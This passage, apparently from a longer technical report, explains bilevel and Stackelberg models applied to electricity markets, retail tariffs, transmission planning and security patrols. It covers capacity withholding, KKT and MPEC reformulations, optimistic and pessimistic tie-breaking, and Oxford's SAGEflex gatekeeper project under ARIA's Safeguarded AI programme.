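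Security policies are easier to test where participants respond often and leave a record. Taylor and colleagues contrast airport security with credit card fraud, where companies see many attacks, can usually tell afterwards which transactions were fraudulent, and can try several defences at once. Tambe's group also built a security game for one of these easier settings, ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro. The stations had no barriers, about 300,000 people rode the trains every day, and fare evasion cost an estimated 5.6 million dollars a year. Riders learn how often inspectors check tickets and decide whether to buy one. When Tambe and colleagues described the system, the sheriff's department was running patrols on the computed schedules and measuring the revenue recovered.

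## Bilevel models of electricity markets and tariffs

Electricity markets give modellers much of what the airports could not. Participants respond every hour, the operator records what they do, and most of what they want is money. Modellers use three main kinds of bilevel model, which differ in who leads:

- A generator leads and the market operator follows. The generator decides how much capacity to offer, and the operator then picks the cheapest mix of offers that meets demand.
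- A retailer leads and households follow. The retailer publishes a tariff, and households decide when to run the dishwasher or charge the car.
- A planner or regulator leads and firms follow. The planner builds power lines or sets network charges, and firms decide where to build plants and what to offer.

In the first model the leader is a generator, not a policy-maker. It leads only because it makes its offer before the operator clears the market. The generator itself follows the regulator who writes the market's rules, so anyone who wants to check those rules must first work out the generator's best offer.

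### Market clearing as a linear program

The operator clears the market by collecting the generators' offers and deciding how much each plant will run. Bylling (2018), in *Bilevel Optimization with Applications in Energy*, gives the simplest version of this problem, a linear program that minimizes generation cost while output equals demand and no plant exceeds its capacity. Demand is fixed in this version because most consumers do not see the hourly price and so have no reason to react to it.

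Take a market with a demand of 100 MW. A large generator has 80 MW of capacity that costs €10 per MWh to run. Its rivals have 40 MW at €20 and another 100 MW at €60. Everyone offers at cost, and the large generator chooses only the quantity x that it offers. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the outputs of the three groups of plants, cheapest first, the operator's problem is:

- minimize 10y₁ + 20y₂ + 60y₃
- subject to y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 100
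- and 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ x, 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 40, 0 ≤ y₃ ≤ 100.

The same calculation gives the price. Every constraint in a linear program has a *dual variable*, which measures how much the lowest possible cost would change if the number on the constraint's right-hand side rose by one. For the constraint that output equals demand, this is the cost of serving one more megawatt for an hour, and the market uses it as the price. If the large generator offers all 80 MW, the €20 plants supply the other 20 MW and have spare capacity. They would supply one more megawatt for an hour at a cost of €20, so every generator receives €20 per MWh.

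### A generator that holds back capacity

At that price, the large generator earns €10 on each of its 80 MW, or €800 an hour. It can do much better by offering less:

| Large generator offers | Output at €20 | Output at €60 | Price | Large generator's profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 20 MW | 0 | €20 | €800 |
| 61 MW | 39 MW | 0 | €20 | €610 |
| 59 MW | 40 MW | 1 MW | €60 | €2,950 |
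| 40 MW | 40 MW | 20 MW | €60 | €2,000 |

With 59 MW on offer, the cheap plants together fall one megawatt short of demand. The operator has to call on a €60 plant, and the price triples for everybody. The generator gives up its profit on 21 MW and gains €40 an hour on each of the other 59. If offers come in whole megawatts, 59 is its best response. (At exactly 60 MW the price could be anything from €20 to €60, a difficulty that the next section takes up.)

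Suppose the regulator specifies a price of at most €40. In a world model where generators offer all their capacity, the price is €20 below this limit, but under the best response it exceeds the limit. Consumers then pay €6,000 an hour instead of €2,000. Most of the extra €4,000 goes to the large generator and the owners of the €20 plants, but €250 is wasted because more expensive plants generate power that cheaper ones could have supplied.

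Economists call this capacity withholding. *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity market* (2026) describes it as a prominent form of market power abuse and likewise explains that offering less capacity can raise the clearing price and therefore the profit on the remaining capacity.

Requiring the generator to offer at least 61 MW restores the specification. The price is then €20 for any offer the rule allows, and because the generator earns €10 on every megawatt it sells, it offers all 80 MW. To prove that the specification holds, the regulator doesn't need to know the generator's objective, only that the generator obeys the rule. Ensuring compliance may take some policing, because an outside observer can't easily tell withheld capacity from a broken turbine.

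However, the duty no longer keeps the price down if demand rises even slightly, to 102 MW, because the required 61 MW from the large generator and the 40 MW from the €20 plants are not enough. The large generator then offers only the required 61 MW, the price returns to €60, and the generator earns €3,050. Setting the duty at 39 MW below demand, rather than at a fixed 61 MW, would avoid this.

A verifier who doesn't know about a generator's contracts can also get its response wrong, in either direction. If the generator has already sold 60 MW at a fixed price, it gains nothing on those sales from a high market price, and if it produces only 59 MW it has to buy the missing megawatt at €60. It would earn €250 an hour less by offering 59 MW than by offering everything. German generators sell much of their output in advance, so *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity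 market* also looks for the opposite abuse, in which a firm runs plants at a loss to push the price down. A later section covers the evidence on how generators bid in practice.

### Replacing the follower by its optimality conditions

With three groups of plants, a table is enough to find the generator's best offer. A real market has hundreds of plants and many hours, and standard software can't handle a constraint that reads "y solves another optimization problem". The usual remedy is to replace that constraint with equations and inequalities that are true exactly when y is optimal. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. For the operator's problem, the modeller derives them as follows:

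1. Keep the operator's own constraints.
2. Give each constraint a dual variable. The price π belongs to the constraint that output equals demand, μᵢ ≥ 0 to the capacity limit of plant group i, and νᵢ ≥ 0 to the requirement that its output is not negative.
3. Require that costs and prices balance for each group: cᵢ − π + μᵢ − νᵢ = 0, where cᵢ is the group's cost per MWh.
4. Require that μᵢ × (capacityᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 and νᵢ × yᵢ = 0, so that a dual variable can be positive only if its limit binds.

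Under these conditions, a plant running at part of its capacity has a cost equal to the price, a plant running at full capacity has a cost no higher than the price, and an idle plant has a cost no lower than the price. With x = 59, the conditions hold for outputs of 59, 40 and 1, a price of 60, μ₁ = 50 and μ₂ = 40. The value of μ₁ is the saving from one more megawatt of the large generator's capacity, which would replace output costing €60 with output costing €10.

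The modeller then replaces the follower's problem with these conditions, adding them as constraints to the leader's problem. This gives a single optimization problem over x, y and all the dual variables, known as a *mathematical program with equilibrium constraints* (MPEC). The generator now formally chooses the price and its rivals' output too, but the conditions determine both unless more than one solution satisfies them.

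The products in step 4 make the MPEC hard to solve. If everything else is linear, the modeller can replace each product with a 0-or-1 switch that determines which of the two factors must be zero. Antunes, Alves and Ecer, in *Bilevel optimization to deal with demand response in power grids*, credit this method to a 1981 paper by Fortuny-Amat and McCarl. Like DOBSS, the airport scheduler, the method uses a large constant M, and a badly chosen M can produce wrong answers, as a later section explains.

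Another product is in the generator's own objective, because its revenue is the price times its output and both are now unknowns. A theorem called *strong duality* helps here. It holds that the lowest cost of a linear program equals a total computed from its dual variables, which in this market gives

10y₁ + 20y₂ + 60y₃ = 100π − xμ₁ − 40μ₂ − 100μ₃.

The term xμ₁ is the large generator's profit, since μ₁ is what it earns per megawatt when it sells everything it offers and is zero otherwise. Rearranging gives

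profit = 100π − 40μ₂ − 100μ₃ − (10y₁ + 20y₂ + 60y₃).

In words, the large generator's profit is what consumers pay minus the rivals' profits and the cost of all generation. At x = 59 this is 6,000 − 1,600 − 0 − 1,450 = 2,950, as before. The substitution is exact, and the objective is now linear because the right-hand side contains no products of unknowns. *Incentive-Based Regulatory Mechanism for Tariff Design in District Heating and Cooling Networks* (2026) uses the same substitution for a heating supplier's revenue.

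Strong duality can also replace step 4. If the outputs satisfy the operator's constraints and the dual variables satisfy theirs, a single equation setting the two totals equal guarantees that the outputs and dual variables are optimal. Antunes and colleagues note a drawback, which is that this equation contains products of the leader's decisions and the follower's dual variables, such as xμ₁.

### When the replacement is exact

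The KKT conditions describe the follower's best responses exactly if the follower's problem is *convex* and satisfies a *constraint qualification*. In a convex problem, the average of any two permitted choices is also permitted and costs no more than the average of their costs. A constraint qualification is a technical condition that ensures suitable dual variables exist. Antunes and colleagues note that, under these conditions, the MPEC is equivalent to the optimistic form of the bilevel problem, in which followers break ties in the leader's favour. A linear program such as the operator's is always convex and needs no separate qualification.

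If the follower's problem is not convex, points that are not best responses can also satisfy the KKT conditions. Suppose a follower minimizes −y² for y between −1 and 2. The best response is y = 2, but y = −1 and y = 0 also satisfy the conditions. A leader who prefers y = 0 can therefore solve the MPEC and get y = 0, even though a rational follower would choose y = 2.

Without a constraint qualification, the KKT conditions can exclude the follower's best response. For example, if a follower minimizes y subject to y² ≤ 0, the best response is y = 0, because no other choice is feasible. But the KKT conditions require 1 + 2λy = 0 for some λ, which is impossible at y = 0. An MPEC that replaces the follower's problem with these conditions therefore has no solution.

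For a verifier, conditions that leave out the participants' real response are worse than conditions that only let in extra ones. With extra responses, a proof that the specification holds for all of them still covers the real one, though some good policies fail the check. If the real response is missing, the policy can violate the specification despite the proof.

Many electricity problems are not convex. For example, a power plant is either on or off and may have to run for several hours once it is on, and a dishwasher has to finish its cycle. In *Bilevel Transmission Expansion Planning with Joint Chance-Constrained Dispatch* (2025), the operator must keep the risk of breaking its limits low when wind and solar output is uncertain, and this requirement alone makes market clearing non-convex. Antunes and colleagues describe several tariff studies that, because of non-convexity, search through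 possible tariffs by trial and error and solve the household's problem again for each one, instead of using the KKT conditions.

### Several generators at once

So far only one firm has acted strategically. If several firms do, each firm's problem is an MPEC that takes the other firms' offers as given, and the modeller looks for a set of offers in which no firm would change its own. This is an *equilibrium problem with equilibrium constraints*. It has no single objective to optimize, and it may have no solution or many.

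The 100 MW market shows how this affects a check. Suppose the regulator splits the large generator into two independent firms with 40 MW each. If both offer all their capacity, the price is €20 and each earns €400 an hour. But either firm can raise the price to €60, and its own profit to €950 an hour, by cutting its offer to 19 MW. In every equilibrium (again excluding totals of exactly 60 MW), the two firms together offer 59 MW and the price is €60, so the split does not help consumers.

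A split into four firms with 20 MW each has both a low-price and a high-price equilibrium. If all four offer everything, the price is €20 and each earns €200. This is an equilibrium because no firm can profitably raise the price alone. In the high-price equilibrium, three of the firms offer 15 MW and the fourth offers 14, the price is €60, and each earns at least €700. A firm that went back to offering 20 MW would bring the price down and earn only €200, so the firms can stay at this equilibrium without colluding.

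A common way to solve such problems is to replace each firm's offer in turn with its best response, and stop when no firm changes its offer. Starting from full offers, this procedure stops at once in the four-firm market and gives a price of €20. The specification would pass, although other equilibria violate it. A verifier therefore needs to check every equilibrium, or the regulator needs a rule that removes those that violate the specification. If each of the four firms must offer at least 16 MW, the total can't fall below 64 MW and the price stays at €20.

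Firms also compete through what they build. *Generation Expansion Equilibria with Predictive Dispatch Model* (2024) points out that traditional planning models assume one central planner who minimizes total cost, so they leave out the profit motives of the companies that decide whether to invest. Models with several strategic investors include those motives but are very hard to solve.

### Households that answer a tariff

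Retail tariffs are closer to the usual idea of a policy, with one leader and many small followers. France has long had a tariff with peak and off-peak hours. *Joint Design of Time-of-Use Schedules and Price Levels* (Bulaich Mehamdi, van Ackooij and colleagues, 2026) models a retailer that chooses both the hours of each period and the prices.

In their model, each household has a preferred pattern of use over the day. It can move consumption from one hour to another within limits, but its daily total stays fixed. Moving costs it some discomfort, which grows with the square of the amount moved. The household minimizes its bill plus this discomfort. If no limit binds, its consumption in hour t is

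preferred consumption − α × (price in hour t − average price),

where α measures how flexible the household is.

For example, a household might want to use 6 kWh at peak and 4 kWh off-peak in a day with two periods. The retailer charges €0.30 per kWh at peak and €0.20 off-peak, and α is 20. The peak price is €0.05 above the average, so the household moves 1 kWh and uses 5 kWh in each period. A retailer that assumed fixed consumption would expect €1.80 from the peak period and €0.80 from the off-peak period, but it gets €1.50 and €1.00. Bulaich Mehamdi and colleagues warn that a retailer that ignores this response overestimates peak revenue and underestimates off-peak revenue. Large price differences can even change which hours are the peak.

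Households can also refuse the offer and take another one. If they could not, a profit-maximizing retailer would charge the highest price allowed. Earlier models often capped the average price instead of letting households leave. In the new model, each household compares the tariff with its best alternative, and its willingness to sign up falls gradually as the tariff gets worse. Its response is unique, so the retailer's result does not depend on how ties are broken.

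Bulaich Mehamdi and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 simulated French households with profiles based on real data. They compared tariffs with two or three periods with an ideal tariff whose price can change at every time step. The simpler tariffs cost the retailer an estimated 1.3 to 13.8 per cent of its profit with two periods, and 0.6 to 6.6 per cent with three, though customers may well value the simplicity. The simulated households respond by the same formula that the retailer optimizes against, much as the simulated attackers did at the airports, so the test can't confirm that real households behave this way.

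A retailer's profit is also not a safety specification. Antunes and colleagues warn that time-of-use tariffs can penalize people who can't shift their consumption, and that low-income households often can't. A specification about heating or affordability would have to hold for each of those households, because an average over 5,000 homes could hide the ones for which it fails.

### Planners and regulators

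Households can move load to another hour, but over several years they can also invest, for example in solar panels, which changes how much revenue a price rise brings in. *Optimal Solar Investment and Operation under Asymmetric Net Metering* (2026) studies tariffs that set different prices for electricity that a household buys from the grid and electricity that it sells back. If the regulator raises the buying price, households install more panels and buy less from the grid, so an analyst who holds the number of panels fixed overstates the extra revenue. If the regulator cuts the selling price, households install fewer panels, and the analyst understates the effect of the cut.

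Freitas Gomes, Abdin and colleagues (2026), in *New electric vehicle charging rate design*, model a regulator who must recover the cost of the grid through network charges, while households choose solar panels, batteries and charging times. If households avoid the charges, the regulator has to raise them, so the charges and the responses have to be solved together as an MPEC. One option is a separate time-of-use rate for car charging, measured inside the charger, with a flat rate for the rest of the home. If the network charge depends only on energy used, this option saves a household between $64 and $110 a year compared with a flat rate throughout, depending on how much grid reinforcement is still to come. Households that can also invest in solar panels and batteries save more with a time-of-use rate for the whole home, so the best rate depends on which households the regulator has in mind.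 The study's policy background dates from about 2021, when most of these options were still new.

The largest effect is in a study of power lines. Domeshek, Graf and Ünel (2025), in *Coordinated vs. Sequential Transmission Planning*, examine PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 American states and the District of Columbia. American operators usually plan in sequence. They first decide where future power plants will go as if electricity could travel anywhere without limit, then work out which lines those plants would need. Domeshek and colleagues compared this method with a model that chooses plants, storage and lines together, so that the location of plants responds to the cost of lines. In the case closest to PJM's own assumptions, the results up to 2045 were:

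| | Sequential plan | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| New transmission (GW-miles) | 27,489 | 5,989 |
| Cost of transmission ($ billion) | 26 | 4 |
| Cost of plants and storage ($ billion) | 208 | 211 |
| Operating cost ($ billion) | 385 | 382 |
| Total cost ($ billion) | 620 | 597 |

The sequential plan puts solar farms where the sun is best and gas plants where they are cheapest to build, so it needs long lines to connect them. The joint plan uses slightly worse sites closer to the demand and saves about $23 billion, or 3.7 per cent, with no loss of reliability. It also needed less transmission in all eight combinations of gas price, demand and reliability rule that Domeshek and colleagues tried, although the saving ranged from 1.1 to 30.7 per cent.

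This is strong evidence that a fixed forecast of where plants will go can distort a plan, but the joint plan is not a bilevel model, because a single planner places the power plants. In much of PJM, private companies decide where to build them. Domeshek and colleagues explain that the two approaches give the same result in theory if competition is perfect, the planner maximizes welfare and companies pay efficient prices for transmission. The $23 billion therefore depends on companies choosing the sites that an efficient planner would choose.

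The direction of the error depends on the forecast. Domeshek and colleagues cite an earlier study of the eastern United States in which joint planning called for more transmission than a sequential plan that placed new plants to suit the existing grid. An analyst who knows that a model leaves out the response therefore can't correct for it just by adding a safety margin, because the margin might be in the wrong direction.

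If companies have market power, new lines change how they behave. In the 100 MW market, a new line that brought in another 50 MW at €20 would make withholding unprofitable. The large generator would have to cut its offer to 9 MW to raise the price to €60, and it would then earn €450 an hour, compared with €800 without withholding. *Transmission Benefits and Cost Allocation under Ambiguity* (2024) assumes perfect competition but notes that including strategic behaviour would probably shift the estimated benefits of new lines from generators to consumers. *Gradient Methods for Scalable Multi-value Electricity Network Expansion Planning* (2024) describes bilevel models that include this behaviour, in which the planner anticipates the investments and bids of profit-maximizing generators.

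### SAGEflex and the ARIA programme

Software will probably make many of the decisions that these models assign to participants, because few people want to reschedule a car charger every hour. SAGEflex (Safeguarded AI Agents for Grid-Edge Flexibility), a project at the University of Oxford, works on safety guarantees for such software. According to *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project page of Oxford's Power Systems Architecture Lab (PSAL), Britain will connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its grid over the next decade. Small changes in when these devices run could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants, but there are too many devices for one central computer to direct.

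The project uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI agents learn by trial and error to act well together. Researchers have worked on this for years, but grid operators have not adopted it. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* attributes this to a lack of safety guarantees. The team, led by Thomas Morstyn with Jakob Foerster, planned to develop rigorous safety specifications, a series of increasingly difficult test problems, and a software platform for training and comparing agents. It also planned to connect the platform to a "gatekeeper", which lets an agent act only if its actions pass a safety check.

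PSAL Oxford lists two main results from 2026. One is a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits. The other demonstrates that AI data centres could help stabilize the grid's frequency by capping their processors' power from moment to moment. Both are useful for running a grid, but PSAL Oxford does not present either as a proof of safety.

The gatekeeper idea came from the project's funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and aimed to build the kind of world models, specifications and verifiers described in that paper. SAGEflex was in the part of the programme meant to demonstrate them in real applications.

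ARIA has since moved the applications work to cybersecurity and cancelled a planned second call for projects on physical systems such as power grids. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, it explains that AI capabilities advanced faster than it had projected and that it had been wrong to think high-risk AI might not become openly available. First-phase projects continue to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as programme director. ARIA published a revised plan in May 2026 and has put £22 million into eight new cybersecurity projects. It still names grid balancing as a field where it might demonstrate its tools.

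## Which best response the model assumes when there are several

In the two-target security game, the attacker is indifferent between the targets if the patrol is at A two thirds of the time. The standard solution assumes he attacks B, where the defender loses 0.67 on average. If he attacks A instead, the defender loses 3.33, so the assumption about ties determines whether the schedule meets a specification that the average loss be at most 0.8.

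Optimization algorithms end at ties like this in most cases because they avoid giving any target too much or too little coverage, as Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) explain in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*.

### Optimistic and pessimistic solutions

As before, F(x, y) is the leader's cost and S(x) is the set of the follower's best responses to x. The two standard assumptions give two different problems:

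- The *optimistic* (or strong) solution minimizes F(x, y) over x and over every y in S(x). The follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.
- The *pessimistic* (or weak) solution minimizes, over x, the largest value that F(x, y) takes for any y in S(x). The follower breaks ties against the leader.

A safety constraint G(x, y) ≤ 0 also depends on this choice. Under the optimistic assumption, it has to hold only for the best response the leader hopes for, while the pessimistic assumption requires it to hold for every best response.

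In the two-target game the assumptions disagree about a single schedule:

| Chance that the patrol is at A | Attacker's best responses | Loss if he favours the defender | Loss if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.660 | A | 3.400 | 3.400 |
| 2/3 | A and B | 0.667 | 3.333 |
| 0.670 | B | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| 0.700 | B | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The optimistic solution is c = 2/3. A pessimistic defender wants c as close to 2/3 as possible but still above it, so that the attacker strictly prefers B. Because there is no smallest number above 2/3, every such schedule can be improved slightly, and the pessimistic loss can get arbitrarily close to 0.667 but never reach it. Guo and colleagues say that the security literature adopted the optimistic version mainly because a pessimistic solution may not exist.

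### The case for the optimistic assumption

It seems odd to assume that a terrorist will do the police a favour. But the people who use the assumption don't need him to, because they have the following argument:

1. Suppose the optimistic solution x relies on a response y that ties with others. The leader can usually find some other policy x′ to which y is the only best response.
2. If the leader plays x with probability 1 − α and x′ with probability α, then y becomes the only best response, however small α is. It tied for best against x and is strictly best against x′.
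3. The leader's expected payoff changes smoothly with α, so a small α costs the leader very little.
4. The leader can therefore get as close as it likes to the optimistic value from a follower who owes it nothing.

In the two-target game, the schedule x′ keeps the patrol at A all the time. With α = 0.1, the patrol is at A 70 per cent of the time and the loss is 0.7. The leader in Conitzer's small game of Up and Down used the same method, playing Up 49 per cent of the time because at 50 per cent the follower is indifferent and the leader could get either 2.5 or 0.5.

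Steps 2 and 3 are simple algebra, so the argument depends on step 1. Its main support is von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), which shows that the payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium form an interval, and that this interval shrinks to a single number in generic games. Roughly, "generic" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if all the payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous distribution. So in almost every finite game, the optimistic and pessimistic values are the same. Their later paper, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), also analyses the exceptional games.

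This is a good defence of the optimistic *value*, because 0.667 is the right answer under either assumption if the defender only wants to know how low the loss can go. It doesn't show that the defender should use the optimistic *schedule*.

### Why a mixed commitment is usually fragile

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimistic solution unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that, for almost all payoffs, the leader has exactly one optimal commitment, which is either a single action and stable or a mix of actions and unstable.

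The proof is mostly geometry:

1. For each follower action, collect all the leader's mixed strategies to which that action is a best response. Each collection is a region with flat sides and corners. In the two-target game, the regions are the values of c from 0 to 2/3 (for A) and from 2/3 to 1 (for B).
2. Inside a region the follower's action doesn't change, so the leader's payoff is linear and is highest at a corner.
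3. If the best corner is not a single action, it lies on the border between two regions, where the follower has two best responses.
4. The leader's payoffs from those two responses are weighted sums of different random numbers. They are equal with probability zero, so one response is almost certainly worse for the leader.

The difference is also seldom tiny. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the two responses differ by at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/W. In the two-target game the difference is 2.67, four times the loss that the optimistic model predicts.

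This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir, because the leader can still move slightly away from the tie. But the theorem makes it important to decide how far to move. At c = 0.67 the attacker expects 2.01 from B and 1.98 from A. If he attacks A anyway, he gives up 0.03 and the defender loses 3.3. Bulinski and colleagues warn about followers like this, who make a small sacrifice, perhaps by accident, and do a lot of damage. (The next section covers these δ-best responses.) At c = 0.75 the attacker would give up 0.75 by attacking A, and the defender's predicted loss is still only 0.75, so a specification of 0.8 leaves room for a sensible margin.

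The theorem covers finite games with random payoffs, whereas real payoffs come from experts' formulas. This difference matters less because one version of the theorem requires only the leader's payoffs to be random and allows any payoffs for the follower. Zero-sum games are an exception, because responses that are equally good for the follower also give the leader equal payoffs, so every solution is stable. But security games are generally not zero-sum, and they are used to recommend random schedules.

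### When no small change will work

The argument for optimism also assumes that the leader can make the small change. Practical constraints may prevent this, since a patrol has to follow a route and an air marshal has to take a series of flights that ends at home.

Suppose the only way to reach terminal A is through car park B, and the police can send out a patrol on half of all days. A patrol can stop at B or continue to A and cover both. The attacker gains 1 from attacking either target if it is uncovered and nothing if it is covered. If the attacked target is uncovered, the defender loses 10 at A and 1 at B.

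The best schedule under either assumption sends every patrol through to A, so both targets are covered on half of all days and the attacker is indifferent between them. The defender loses 0.5 if the attacker picks B (the optimistic value) and 5 if the attacker picks A (the pessimistic value). To make B the more attractive target, the police would have to cover A more often than B, and no route allows this.

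The example isn't generic, because it needs the attacker to value the two targets exactly equally, but such ties are easy to produce in practice. IRIS bases each flight's value on its attributes, so two flights with the same attributes get the same value.

Guo and colleagues give an example with four targets and one patrol. If the patrol can go anywhere, the best coverage is 1/5 for the second target and 4/15 for each of the others. The attacker is then indifferent among all four, and the defender can steer him to the second by moving a little coverage away from it. If the patrol must follow one of four permitted schedules, the optimistic solution uses three of them a third of the time each. Its predicted payoff of −1/3 assumes that the attacker picks the second target, but no nearby mixture makes him prefer it. With a small change to the solution, the defender can get at best close to −2/3.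 A very different mixture, half the first schedule and half the fourth, can be adjusted to give almost −1/2.

In this example, the optimistic model therefore predicts a payoff that the defender can't get and selects a schedule that is worse than another available one. Guo and colleagues show that, in general, the selected schedule can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative.

Guo and colleagues propose to rate each schedule by its *utility guarantee*, the highest worst-case payoff the defender can approach by playing schedules arbitrarily close to it. A target is *inducible* if some schedule makes it the attacker's only best response. In the car park example, terminal A is inducible and B is not, so the defender shouldn't count on an attack on B. A schedule with the highest guarantee, which they call an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, always exists, and this removes the old objection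 to pessimism.

This paper names ARMOR and IRIS among the systems that use the optimistic assumption, and one of its co-authors is Tambe, whose group built the airport systems. Guo and colleagues say that an agency relying on optimistic results might buy too few patrols or the wrong kind, and that published comparisons between computed and human schedules may need to be reassessed. They don't show that any deployed schedule was wrong. The concern is greater for IRIS because marshals' tours restrict its schedules.

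### A tie that the market's rules can settle

In the 100 MW electricity market, the large generator withheld capacity to raise the price from €20 to €60, and a requirement to offer at least 61 MW stopped it. Suppose the regulator rounds the requirement down to 60 MW. If the generator offers exactly 60 MW, its plants and the rivals' 40 MW at €20 exactly meet demand. Supplying one more megawatt would cost €60, and supplying one less would save €20. Any price from €20 to €60 therefore clears the market, and the operator needs a rule for choosing one.

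The generator knows the convention and makes its offer accordingly. It earns €800 an hour if it offers all 80 MW.

| Price chosen at the tie | Generator's profit from offering 60 MW | Its best offer | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 (lowest) | €600 | 80 MW | €20 |
| €40 (midpoint) | €1,800 | 60 MW | €40 |
| €60 (highest) | €3,000 | 60 MW | €60 |

The same duty can meet the regulator's €40 limit easily, meet it exactly, or break it, depending on one of the market's rules.

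This tie is easier to deal with than the attacker's because a verifier can read the rulebook, but the modeller may not notice it. In the single-level version of the generator's problem (the MPEC), the price is one of the variables that the generator formally chooses, so the software will pick €60. That solution is optimistic for the generator but the worst one for the regulator, so a modeller who reports "the optimistic solution" should say which of them it favours. A duty of 61 MW avoids the problem under every convention.

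### An electricity tariff with ties all day

Most research on electricity tariffs assumes, often without saying so, that households break ties in the retailer's favour. Kis, Kovács and Mészáros (2021), in *On Optimistic and Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Models for Demand Response Management*, calculated how much difference this assumption makes.

In the case study, a retailer sets a price for each of 24 hours. Every price must be between 2 and 6 cents per kWh, and the average can't exceed 4. The retailer buys power at the prices recorded on the Hungarian exchange on 1 January 2020. Its consumers fall into nine groups. Eight groups, with 1,000 households in total, run dishwashers and washing machines within different time windows. The ninth consists of 20 people who charge electric cars overnight. All consumers prefer to start sooner.

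The optimistic tariff falls during the day by just enough to offset the households' impatience, so a household's net benefit is 5.155 cents per kWh whichever hour it picks between 8 in the morning and 8 in the evening. The model assumes that each group chooses the hour most profitable for the retailer, which gives the retailer a profit of 4,983 cents. If the groups instead choose the equally good hours that are least profitable for the retailer, the appliances all run between 7 and 8 in the evening, when the retailer pays more for power than it charges. The retailer then loses 220 cents under the same tariff.

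Kis and colleagues fix this by adjusting the tariff's prices slightly so that, among tied hours, those with the highest profit margin become the most attractive. Each group then has a single best response, and the retailer gets almost all of the 4,983 cents.

The repair works if the optimistic tariff has no price at its ceiling or no price at its floor. Otherwise it can fail, as another example from the paper shows. A household needs one unit of electricity and values it at 10 in the first hour and 30 in the second. Power costs the retailer 10 in the first hour and 50 in the second, so the retailer wants the household to use the first. Prices must lie between 20 and 40 and average at most 30. The strongest incentive the retailer can offer is to charge 20 and then 40, which leaves the household indifferent. The retailer earns 10 if the household picks the first hour and loses 10 if it picks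 the second. No permitted tariff makes the first hour strictly better, because the price limits rule out the small change that would break the tie, as the routes did in the patrol example.

Both figures from the case study are probably more extreme than they would be in practice. The tariff cancels the households' impatience only because the model assumes that all households in a group have identical preferences and that the retailer knows them exactly. Real households differ, so most would have a favourite hour, and the retailer wouldn't know which. A repair that relies on tiny price differences wouldn't help much if the retailer misjudged those preferences.

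An *intermediate* (or moderate) solution is a compromise between the two assumptions. The modeller picks a weight κ between 0 and 1 and evaluates each policy at

κ × (result if ties go the leader's way) + (1 − κ) × (result if ties go against the leader).

With κ = 1/2, the retailer's original tariff is worth about 2,380 cents. When there are many followers, κ can stand for the share of households that pick the convenient hour, which a retailer could estimate from meter readings. It means much less for a single attacker, who will choose one target or the other. In the two-target game, any κ below 1 leads the defender to move slightly above c = 2/3, as full pessimism does.

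A weighted average can also hide a failure, so the verifier needs the worst case if the specification has to hold whatever the followers do. Kis and colleagues mention two terms for the results of a wrong assumption, both from work by Maria João Alves and Carlos Henggeler Antunes. A *deceiving* solution is the worst outcome for a leader who planned optimistically, such as the loss of 220 cents. A *rewarding* solution is the best outcome for a leader who planned for the worst.

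### Several followers with several equilibria

Several followers respond to each other as well as to the leader. The response set then contains the Nash equilibria of the game that the leader's policy creates among them, and that game may have more than one. For example, the market with four 20 MW firms had one equilibrium at €20 and another at €60.

Optimism is harder to defend with several followers. A single follower gets the same payoff from all its best responses, so it loses nothing by choosing the one the leader prefers. But several followers may get very different payoffs from different equilibria, and they may all prefer one that is bad for the leader, as the four firms prefer the €60 price.

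*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) illustrates the danger with a game in which a leader and two followers each choose 0 or 1. The followers get nothing unless their choices match, and the leader loses the followers' total gain.

| Leader's choice | Each follower's payoff if both choose 0 | Each follower's payoff if both choose 1 | Leader's best and worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
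| 0 | 2 | 3 | −4 and −6 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | −2 and −200 |

Matching on 0 and matching on 1 are both equilibria whatever the leader does. An optimistic leader chooses 1 and hopes for −2, but the followers would rather have 100 each than 1 each, so the leader ends up with −200. A leader who plans for the worst equilibrium chooses 0 and gets at least −6.

Slightly altering the payoffs doesn't help, because each follower would still lose by deviating alone from either equilibrium. The leader has to change the policy enough to eliminate the bad equilibrium, as the regulator did with a minimum offer in the four-firm market. Li and colleagues add that a leader with good information about which equilibrium the followers will choose should plan for that one.

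The followers may also have no equilibrium, which is a worse problem for a verifier. Suppose two sellers have costs of €10 and €20 per unit, and buyers choose the cheaper seller or split equally if the prices match. No pair of prices is then an equilibrium. The low-cost seller wants to charge just under its rival's price, but for any price below the rival's there is a slightly higher one that is still below it. If the rival charges less than €20, the rival either loses money or sells nothing.

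Suppose a regulator asks for proof that the price is at most €15 in every equilibrium. The statement is vacuously true because no equilibrium exists. A proof checker would accept it even though the sellers would go on charging just under €20. A verifier therefore has to confirm that the response set isn't empty before relying on a proof about every response.

Li and colleagues avoid empty sets by using approximate equilibria, in which no follower could gain more than ε by changing only its own action. For example, a price of €19.99 against a rival's €20 qualifies if ε is one cent per unit sold. The leader plans for the worst approximate equilibrium and then lets ε shrink towards zero.

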